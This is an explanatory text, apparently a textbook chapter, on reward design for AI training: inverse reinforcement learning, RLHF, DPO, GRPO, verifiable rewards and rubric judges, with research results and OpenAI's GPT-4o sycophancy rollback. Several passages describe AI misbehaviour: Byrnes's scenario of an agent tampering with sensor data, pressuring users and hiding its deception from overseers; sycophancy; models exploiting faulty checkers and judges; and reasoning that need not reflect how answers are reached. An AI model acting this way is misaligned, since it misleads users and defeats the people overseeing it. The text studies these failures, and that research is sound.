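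Ratner and colleagues used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. A change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the computer infers one common reward that would explain them all.

"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" tests a method in which people write a separate reward for each environment and an algorithm infers a single reward from them. Participants set rewards with sliders, first in grid worlds and then for a robot arm that had to avoid a person and fragile objects. Compared with writing one reward for all the environments, the method took 51.4% less time on average, and in new environments the gap between the true reward achieved and the best possible was 69.8% smaller. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the features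 that mattered. In the grid worlds, the researchers showed the 30 participants what behaviour to produce, so that experiment didn't test whether people can decide what they want.

### Rewards based on measured consequences

In all these methods, people decide in advance what to reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents will need rewards from the world itself to go far beyond human knowledge. They call a reward grounded if it measures the consequences of an action. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who only reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good does not. If experts' predictions determine the reward, the agent can't learn a strategy whose value the experts don't recognise.

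Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. Mathematics is an easy case because software can check a proof. For other tasks, they suggest signals such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change.

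Any single measured signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and produce a single reward. If the user wanted to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent would learn from this reward, while the user's occasional reports of satisfaction would be used to adjust the network. This is a two-level optimisation, with the user's feedback as the upper goal and the measured signals as the lower one. Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of feedback could correct the reward when it encourages the wrong behaviour.

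The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that tuning the network can work only if some setting of it gives a good reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that every reward function in the proposed family would make a powerful agent dangerous, so tuning would only select among bad ones.

The fitness example shows why this is plausible. A capable agent could raise its reward by altering the data from the user's watch, or by pressuring the user to report being satisfied. The designer could add a penalty for deception, but it would apply only when someone discovered the deception, so the agent would also gain by hiding it better. The user's feedback couldn't correct the hidden behaviour either, because the user wouldn't know about it.

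Readers of the essay disagreed about how serious this is. One suggested that developers may have to solve such problems anyway to build extremely capable systems. Another expected fixes to work in every case people test, then fail in more extreme ones. Byrnes thinks developers can train language models not to lie and cheat flagrantly, because people can detect and penalise this. He is more concerned about future agents that learn continuously and get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning.

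Byrnes thinks the human brain learns partly by reinforcement, from innate rewards that include food, pain and the feeling of being liked, and that human social instincts could help designers find a better kind of reward. When a reader asked what stops people from forming a group and admiring one another as much as possible, Byrnes replied that he doesn't yet understand everything about those instincts. Nobody can yet write these instincts down as a reward function, and Silver and Sutton describe their own proposal as a sketch of one possible approach.

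## Learning a reward from human judgements

A designer who can't write a suitable reward by hand can infer one from what people do or choose. This requires an assumption about how people make mistakes, because otherwise the inferred reward will include the mistakes.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas behavioural cloning only copies the behaviour. An agent that knew what a driver was trying to achieve, for example, could pursue the same goal on an unfamiliar road or drive better than the driver.

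*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), set out the problem by describing every reward under which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every policy then earns the same. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breaking rules, such as choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. Another of their rules, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, favours rewards that are zero in most states. These rules select a usable reward, but the observed behaviour provides no evidence that it is the right one.

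Human error makes the problem worse. Suppose a student sets her alarm for six every night and turns it off every morning. She may want to sleep and be acting on that effectively, or she may want to get up and keep failing. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent each explanation as a reward R and a planner p, which turns a person's goals into actions and includes their biases. An explanation fits if p(R) is the observed policy. Every possible reward has a planner that fits, because p could produce the observed policy whatever R is.

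Watching the student in more situations won't show which explanation is right, because the competing explanations predict exactly the same actions. A cautious policy can't guarantee a small shortfall either, because whatever policy the agent follows, some reward that fits the student's behaviour makes the agent's shortfall at least half of the largest possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour would not identify her goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. "She wants nothing and just behaves like this" is about as short as an explanation can be, while a realistic account of her goals and biases is longer. Another explanation, nearly the same length as the realistic one, gives her the opposite goals and a planner that reverses them before acting. The argument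 isn't fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is shortest, but choosing that language would amount to assuming the answer.

The designer therefore has to add an assumption about people that can't be learned by observing them. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This works for a student who occasionally oversleeps, but if she oversleeps every day, the method infers that she prefers to, even if she wants to get up on time.

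In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what a learner could discover about the reward if it had unlimited data and its assumption about human mistakes were exactly right.

| Data | What the learner still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of someone who always acts optimally | Which of the many rewards with the same optimal actions is the true one |
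| Behaviour with random mistakes of a known kind | Potential-based shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Choices between whole attempts, with random mistakes | Potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards for steps that no attempt can reach |
| Choices between parts of attempts, with random mistakes | Rewards for impossible steps |

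Random mistakes in people's choices help reveal how much better one outcome is than another. If people always chose the better of two deliveries, their choices would show that a late parcel is better than a lost one, but not by how much. If they choose a late parcel over a lost one 99% of the time, but an on-time parcel over a late one only 60% of the time, the percentages show that late is nearly as good as on time. This works only if the mistakes follow the pattern the method assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour rarely fits such assumptions perfectly.

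Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent uses the reward in the environment where the designer learned it, but it can matter a great deal in a different environment. Suppose a button opens the left or the right door with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 for either. A learned reward of 0 for the left door and 2 for the right has the same average, so the designer can't tell the two rewards apart by watching a person use the button. In a building where the button always opens the left door, the learned reward for pressing it is 0 instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from behaviour can be wrong in almost any way for actions whose effects have changed.

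### Learning from comparisons

Most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one or give one a mark. Learning from such choices has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. The designer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
4. The designer trains the policy to write answers with high scores.

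The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1.1 gives 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The reward model's loss is −ln P for the answer the person chose. If the model put that answer 1.1 points ahead, the loss is 0.29, and if it put it 1.1 points behind, the loss is 1.39. When 75 out of 100 people choose A, the average loss is lowest at a difference of 1.1.

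Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every answer's score changes none of the probabilities. The formula also requires the choices to be consistent. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 90% of the time. If most people prefer C to A instead, no set of scores fits all three preferences.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) applied the method to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. People compared short segments of an agent's behaviour. A segment's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps, as *B-Pref* (2021) describes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or less than four seconds per label, and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

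In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the method to turn GPT-3, a pretrained language model, into an assistant called InstructGPT. The people who labelled the comparisons found its answers more appropriate than GPT-3's and more likely to follow explicit constraints. The approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

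Developers now combine human preferences with other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

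### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for answers like those people compared, and a policy that moves far from them can get high scores for bad answers. Designers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. The policy π is trained to maximise

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the answers y that π writes. The best possible policy is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the score:

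π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. Since a KL divergence is zero when two policies are the same and positive otherwise, the objective is highest at π = π*.

The coefficient β has a very large effect. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer e¹, or about 2.7, times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

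A small β also exaggerates the majority view. If 75% of people prefer one answer to another, its score is 1.1 points higher, so with β = 1 the policy writes it 75% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds rise from 3:1 to 3¹⁰:1, or about 59,000:1, so the policy almost never writes the answer that 25% of raters preferred.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the formula for the best policy for the score:

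r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · ln Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so β · ln Z cancels. If w is the answer the person chose and l is the one they rejected, the predicted probability of that choice is 1/(1 + e^−d), where

d = β · ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · ln[π(l)/π₀(l)].

The loss is again −ln of that probability, but it is now a function of the policy's parameters. The policy's changes in probability serve as the scores.

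For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, d is 0.1 · ln 4 ≈ 0.14, which gives the person's choice a predicted probability of only 53%. To raise that to 75%, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of 59,000 from its value before training. Small changes per token can produce this factor, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a 100-token answer, raising each token's probability by 12% is enough.

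Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did as well as RLHF or better with almost no tuning. DPO is also simpler because it doesn't need a separate reward model, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable one is hard to train. The open language model families OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 were both trained with a DPO stage.

A reward model can score new answers throughout training, whereas basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and learns from the same human choices, so any bias in those choices still affects the policy.

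### What raters favour

Raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues that found this preference even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Models trained on such judgements can learn to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement, which researchers call sycophancy.

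Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. A rater may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's mistake and so think the correction is wrong. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this conjecture.

Raters can also give longer answers undeserved credit, because a reader who can't check an answer may mistake detail for knowledge. A designer can test for this by counting how often raters chose the longer answer. If always picking the longer answer predicts 65% of the choices and the reward model predicts 70%, much of what the reward model has learned may be a preference for length.

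Raters may also favour confident answers, though this is harder to measure. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, covering successive stages of training. Training after pretraining multiplied the log-probability gap between a model's top two answers by about two to twenty, while accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four tests. Raters' preference for confidence may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 the gap had already grown during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons.

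Raters also can't reward a quality they can't detect. If a proof goes wrong in its ninth step and the rater can follow only the first five, the rater's choice will depend on presentation. Adding raters with the same knowledge doesn't help, since they miss the same error. The designer can have specialists relabel a sample to see how often they overturn the first choice, or give raters tools, such as a way to run the code they are judging.

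Raters also disagree, and the score reflects only how their votes split. If 60% of choices favour a short answer, everyone may slightly prefer it, or 60% of people may want it while 40% strongly dislike it. The score difference is 0.41 in both cases. With β = 0.1 and two answers that were equally likely before training, the trained policy writes the short one 98% of the time. If the designer records who made each choice, they can distinguish the two cases and fit separate scores for different groups. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

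Even one person's choices may not be stable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for biases caused by changes in a rater's state. The reward model could learn these biases, and later training could amplify them.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Suppose a model is equally likely to endorse or correct a user's false belief, and raters choose the endorsement 55% of the time. The endorsement's score is then 0.2 points higher. After training with β = 0.1, the model endorses the belief 88% of the time.

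Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Sycophancy on a prompt increases exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for answers that endorse the false belief than for those that correct it. Since the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, a few very highly rated endorsements can increase sycophancy even if a typical endorsement scores below a typical correction.

They also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on the prompts where endorsements had scored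 higher, and less likely on the others. Training on a biased reward model can therefore make a model more honest about many questions but less honest about the rest, and an average score could hide the decline.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty, 0.2 points in the example above, is just large enough to keep sycophancy at its starting level. They prove that no other correction with this effect changes the trained policy less. However, software has to recognise both the false belief and the endorsement, and training may exploit the software's errors, for example by producing endorsements too subtle for it to detect. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

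### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and user feedback puts the flattering one 2 points ahead. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering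 one leads by 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the odds go from about 55 to 1 in favour of the honest answer to about 7 to 1 against it.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the buttons. But it is consistent with the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, because the person who presses the button is usually the one who wrote the prompt.

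The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But user approval was part of what the training had increased, so it was poor evidence that the training had worked as intended. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when user trials go well.

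### Measuring sycophancy

One common test for sycophancy is to challenge a correct answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks. The paper warns that the result depends on details such as whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. It also warns that researchers often score sycophancy with an automated judge that nobody has compared with human opinion.

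Yao and colleagues point out that the share of changed answers depends on both how strongly a suggestion influences a model and how confident the model was beforehand. Suppose a suggestion reduces the lead of a model's preferred answer by 2 units of log-probability. The model changes its answer if the lead was 1 but not if it was 3, although the suggestion had the same influence in both cases. A low rate of changed answers may therefore mean only that the model is very confident, including when it is wrong.

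Separating the two behaviours showed that they have different origins. Even models that have only been pretrained shift their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and they shift further if the claim comes from a professor than if it comes from a stranger who is usually wrong. Models mostly start giving way to objections in conversation after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models kept most of their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

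These results suggest that RLHF is not the only cause of models giving way. The Tülu 3 version most likely to give way had received only supervised fine-tuning, and training on preferences then reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage of training. The models were small, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may behave differently.

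Models can also be sycophantic about a person's conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases where a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which developers have since replaced, so rates for current assistants may differ.

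Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those in the other group. They also trusted their model more and were more inclined to use it again.

### Feedback from AI models

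A language model can make the comparisons in place of people. The developer writes principles, such as "choose the answer that is more honest about its uncertainty", and has a judge model apply a principle to choose between two answers to a prompt. The developer then uses these choices to train a reward model, or to train the policy directly with DPO. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a well-known version.

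Critics of human labels object partly to their cost and inconsistency. A judge model can label far more pairs than people can, without anyone having to read disturbing text, and a developer who changes a principle can relabel every pair. Outsiders can also read and criticise the principles, whereas the standards of several hundred raters are mostly implicit. Shapira and colleagues add that sycophancy reflects what people prefer, so even a perfect reward model of human choices would reward it. They take this as evidence for feedback based on explicit rules or model judgements.

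That evidence shows a fault in human labels, but it doesn't show that AI labels are free of it. Judge models are trained on human text, and often on human preferences too. Yao and colleagues found that claims in the prompt influenced every model they tested, so a judge that sees the user's opinion may also favour answers that agree with it. Hiding the opinion from the judge may help when the question has a factual answer. Replacing many raters with one judge also removes some useful variety, because different people's careless errors partly cancel out. A single model is likely to repeat its error in every similar pair, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

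The same tests apply to both kinds of label. A designer can test the judge on pairs of answers, one correct and the other wrong but longer, more flattering or more confident, and have specialists check a sample of the judge's choices. People still have to interpret vague principles, since "be respectful" doesn't determine whether to tell someone that their business plan will fail.

### Whether approval is the right target

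Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey on what people expect of AI, in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

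When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions, accuracy was 81.9% for the version told to be accurate, 59.6% for the one without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. A developer who selected models by these ratings would have rejected the most accurate one.

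The study doesn't show that people knowingly prefer false answers. Participants' tasks involved opinions and emails, not the factual questions, so they had little chance to see the difference in accuracy. They may have disliked the accurate version's tone, though it was instructed to be respectful. Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the version without special instructions, so more flattery didn't always earn more approval. The finished emails didn't differ significantly in quality between versions.

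There is still a good case for using preferences. People are the best judges of whether they find a joke funny or an explanation clear, and a developer who overrides their choices needs some other basis for deciding what is good. Cheng and colleagues worry more about incentives. They call for outside accountability because companies that measure satisfaction and use have little reason to remove behaviour that distorts people's judgement if it also keeps them coming back.

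Both sides can agree that people's choices matter but disagree about which choices to count. Someone may give an assistant a thumbs-up for saying they were right in an argument, then wish a month later that it had told them to apologise. As with the student and her alarm, the thumbs-up doesn't show whether they wanted flattery or mistook it for good advice, and collecting more ratings of this kind wouldn't settle it. The designer has to decide whether to trust the first reaction, an informed and considered judgement, or the eventual outcome.

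Immediate approval seems a reasonable target for tone and format, where the user's reaction is most of what matters, but a poor one for facts and for advice whose effects come later. Asking the user again after a month would help with advice, but few users would reply, and other events in the meantime would make the advice's effect hard to isolate. Facts are often easier to assess, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code.

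## Rewarding language models with tests, graders and rubrics

If a program can check whether an answer is correct, it can supply the reward without a person judging each answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers a question, and a program compares the final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the training recipe for Tülu 3 and reports that most open reasoning models now rely on the method.

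*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable whenever possible, so that a program can score the answers. A program always gives the same answer the same score and takes very little compute to run. It is also less susceptible to flattery than a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the designer can work out what behavior it rewards.

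### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model tried. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between the required markers, but did not depend on the quality of the reasoning itself.

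In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. After 10,400 steps, the model, called R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Its answers had grown longer, and it had begun to check its work and try alternatives. Some of the gain came after about 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length and both accuracy and length jumped.

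R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024 and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference.

| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
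| R1, first version | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, second version | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, third version | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The last stage raised the preference score by 25 points but hardly changed performance in mathematics. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it used no reward model for reasoning tasks.

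### One group-relative update

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Like the parcel robot's update, it subtracts the average reward. It then divides by the standard deviation:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

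The model learns nothing from a question if all eight answers get the same reward, as with the 16 failed answers in the earlier example. At a success rate of 5%, this happens 66% of the time, nearly always because all eight answers fail. At 25%, it happens 10% of the time, and at 50%, less than 1%.

A designer should therefore choose questions that the model sometimes solves, and replace them as it improves. A question that was useful at a 50% success rate is mostly wasted at 95%, where all eight answers are correct 66% of the time. For hard questions, the designer can also sample more answers. With 64 attempts at a 5% success rate, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 4%, but sampling for each question takes eight times as much compute.

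The full algorithm also limits how far one update can change an answer's probability (clipping) and adds a small KL penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference model for this penalty with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent changes rather than the total distance from the original model.

Researchers have since adjusted most of these parts. DAPO, a later version of the algorithm, discards groups in which every answer got the same reward. Another version, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model gets mostly right or mostly wrong. A question with one right answer in eight has 66% as much influence as a question with four in eight, compared with 44% without the division.

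Others have tried to do without stored answers. One method rewards each answer that agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which this raised a small Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. But with larger training sets, such methods eventually collapse. In one run, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising because the model's attempts increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

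### Errors in the checker

A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored ones but written differently. Test suites for code more often make the opposite mistake and accept a faulty program because no test covers the case in which it fails.

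Random errors mostly slow learning. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected.

As long as J is positive, training still favours right answers on average. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models are less robust. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

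Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. Researchers trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. A low error rate at the start of training is weak evidence that a checker is safe, because the model's answers will change. The designer can check samples of accepted and rejected answers by hand throughout training.

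### Rewarding the outcome or each step

An outcome reward scores only the final result. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks, and one that goes wrong only in the last of its ten lines gets none. A process reward model scores each step, so it can penalise the two mistakes and give credit for the nine correct lines.

Labels for individual steps are hard to get. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Lightman and colleagues introduced the approach at scale by having people label every step of many solutions, creating the PRM800K dataset. Later researchers estimated the labels instead, by having a model finish the solution many times from each step and counting how often it succeeded. If six of eight attempts succeed after line 3 but only one of eight after line 4, line 4 is probably wrong. Yang and colleagues cite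 evidence that these estimates are often worse than human labels, perhaps because a model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one.

In practice, most developers reward the outcome. DeepSeek rejected process reward models because the model being trained could exploit them and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek also noted that long reasoning often revises earlier statements, which makes it hard to predict the final result from a partial answer. An apparent error may be an idea that the model will later test and discard.

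Gupta and Joshi's survey supports DeepSeek's caution about exploitation. In one study, rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model, so much of the gain had come from wording. In another, a small model's score on school-level word problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model judged its answers. The survey describes a safer use, consulting the step scores only when every answer in a group fails. The scores are also most useful then, because the outcome reward provides no signal.

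But an outcome reward doesn't check the model's reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer changed when the researchers cut its written reasoning short, and whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The paper concludes that outcome rewards are not enough to ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning or that the reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer. If people will read the reasoning to learn from it or to monitor the model, the designer has to train and test for these properties as well as for correct answers.

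### How scoring affects guessing

DeepSeek gave a mathematics answer 1 if it matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options scores 0.25 on average, and a random date for an obscure chemist's birthday scores about 0.003. Training with this rule therefore does not discourage a model from stating guesses as facts. Researchers call such statements hallucinations when they are false.

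A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p > c/(1 + c). With c = 0, the model should always answer. With c = 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and with c = 3, only when it is more than 75% confident. At 60% confidence, an answer is then worth 0.6 − 3 · 0.4 = −0.6. The calculation is the same as for the clinic's testing threshold, and the designer has to choose c in the same way, by deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

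The effect shows up in a single group-relative update. Suppose two of eight answers are right, five are wrong, and one is "I don't know". With no penalty for wrong answers, "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong answers, so training makes it rarer. With a penalty of 3 points, the mean reward is −1.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.80, so "I don't know" gets +0.90, the right answers get +1.46 and the wrong ones get −0.76.

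Penalizing wrong answers can't teach a model to admit ignorance if it never does so in training, because training then has nothing to reinforce. The model may need some demonstrations first. It also needs some internal indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. If it is right 60% of the time and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer makes refusing every question the best policy.

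### Rubrics and language-model judges

There is no stored answer for "Should I worry about this headache?" In 2025, several research teams began training models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If all the criteria describe good features, the reward is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights.

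For a question about a headache, a rubric might give 5 points for saying when to seek emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for mentioning common causes. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7. People can read the criteria and argue about them, whereas a reward model gives only a single score.

A rubric's quality depends heavily on who writes it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while a model trained with rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9. They also cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test, although training with it produced better policies.

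*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how this training fails. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Three more advanced models from different companies then judged the answers by the same rubrics.

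With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. When the weak judge began to mark a criterion as met, all three panel members disagreed 39% of the time at the start of training on medical questions and 65% of the time by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion.

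The second problem lay in the rubrics, and a better judge did not solve it. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge over the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

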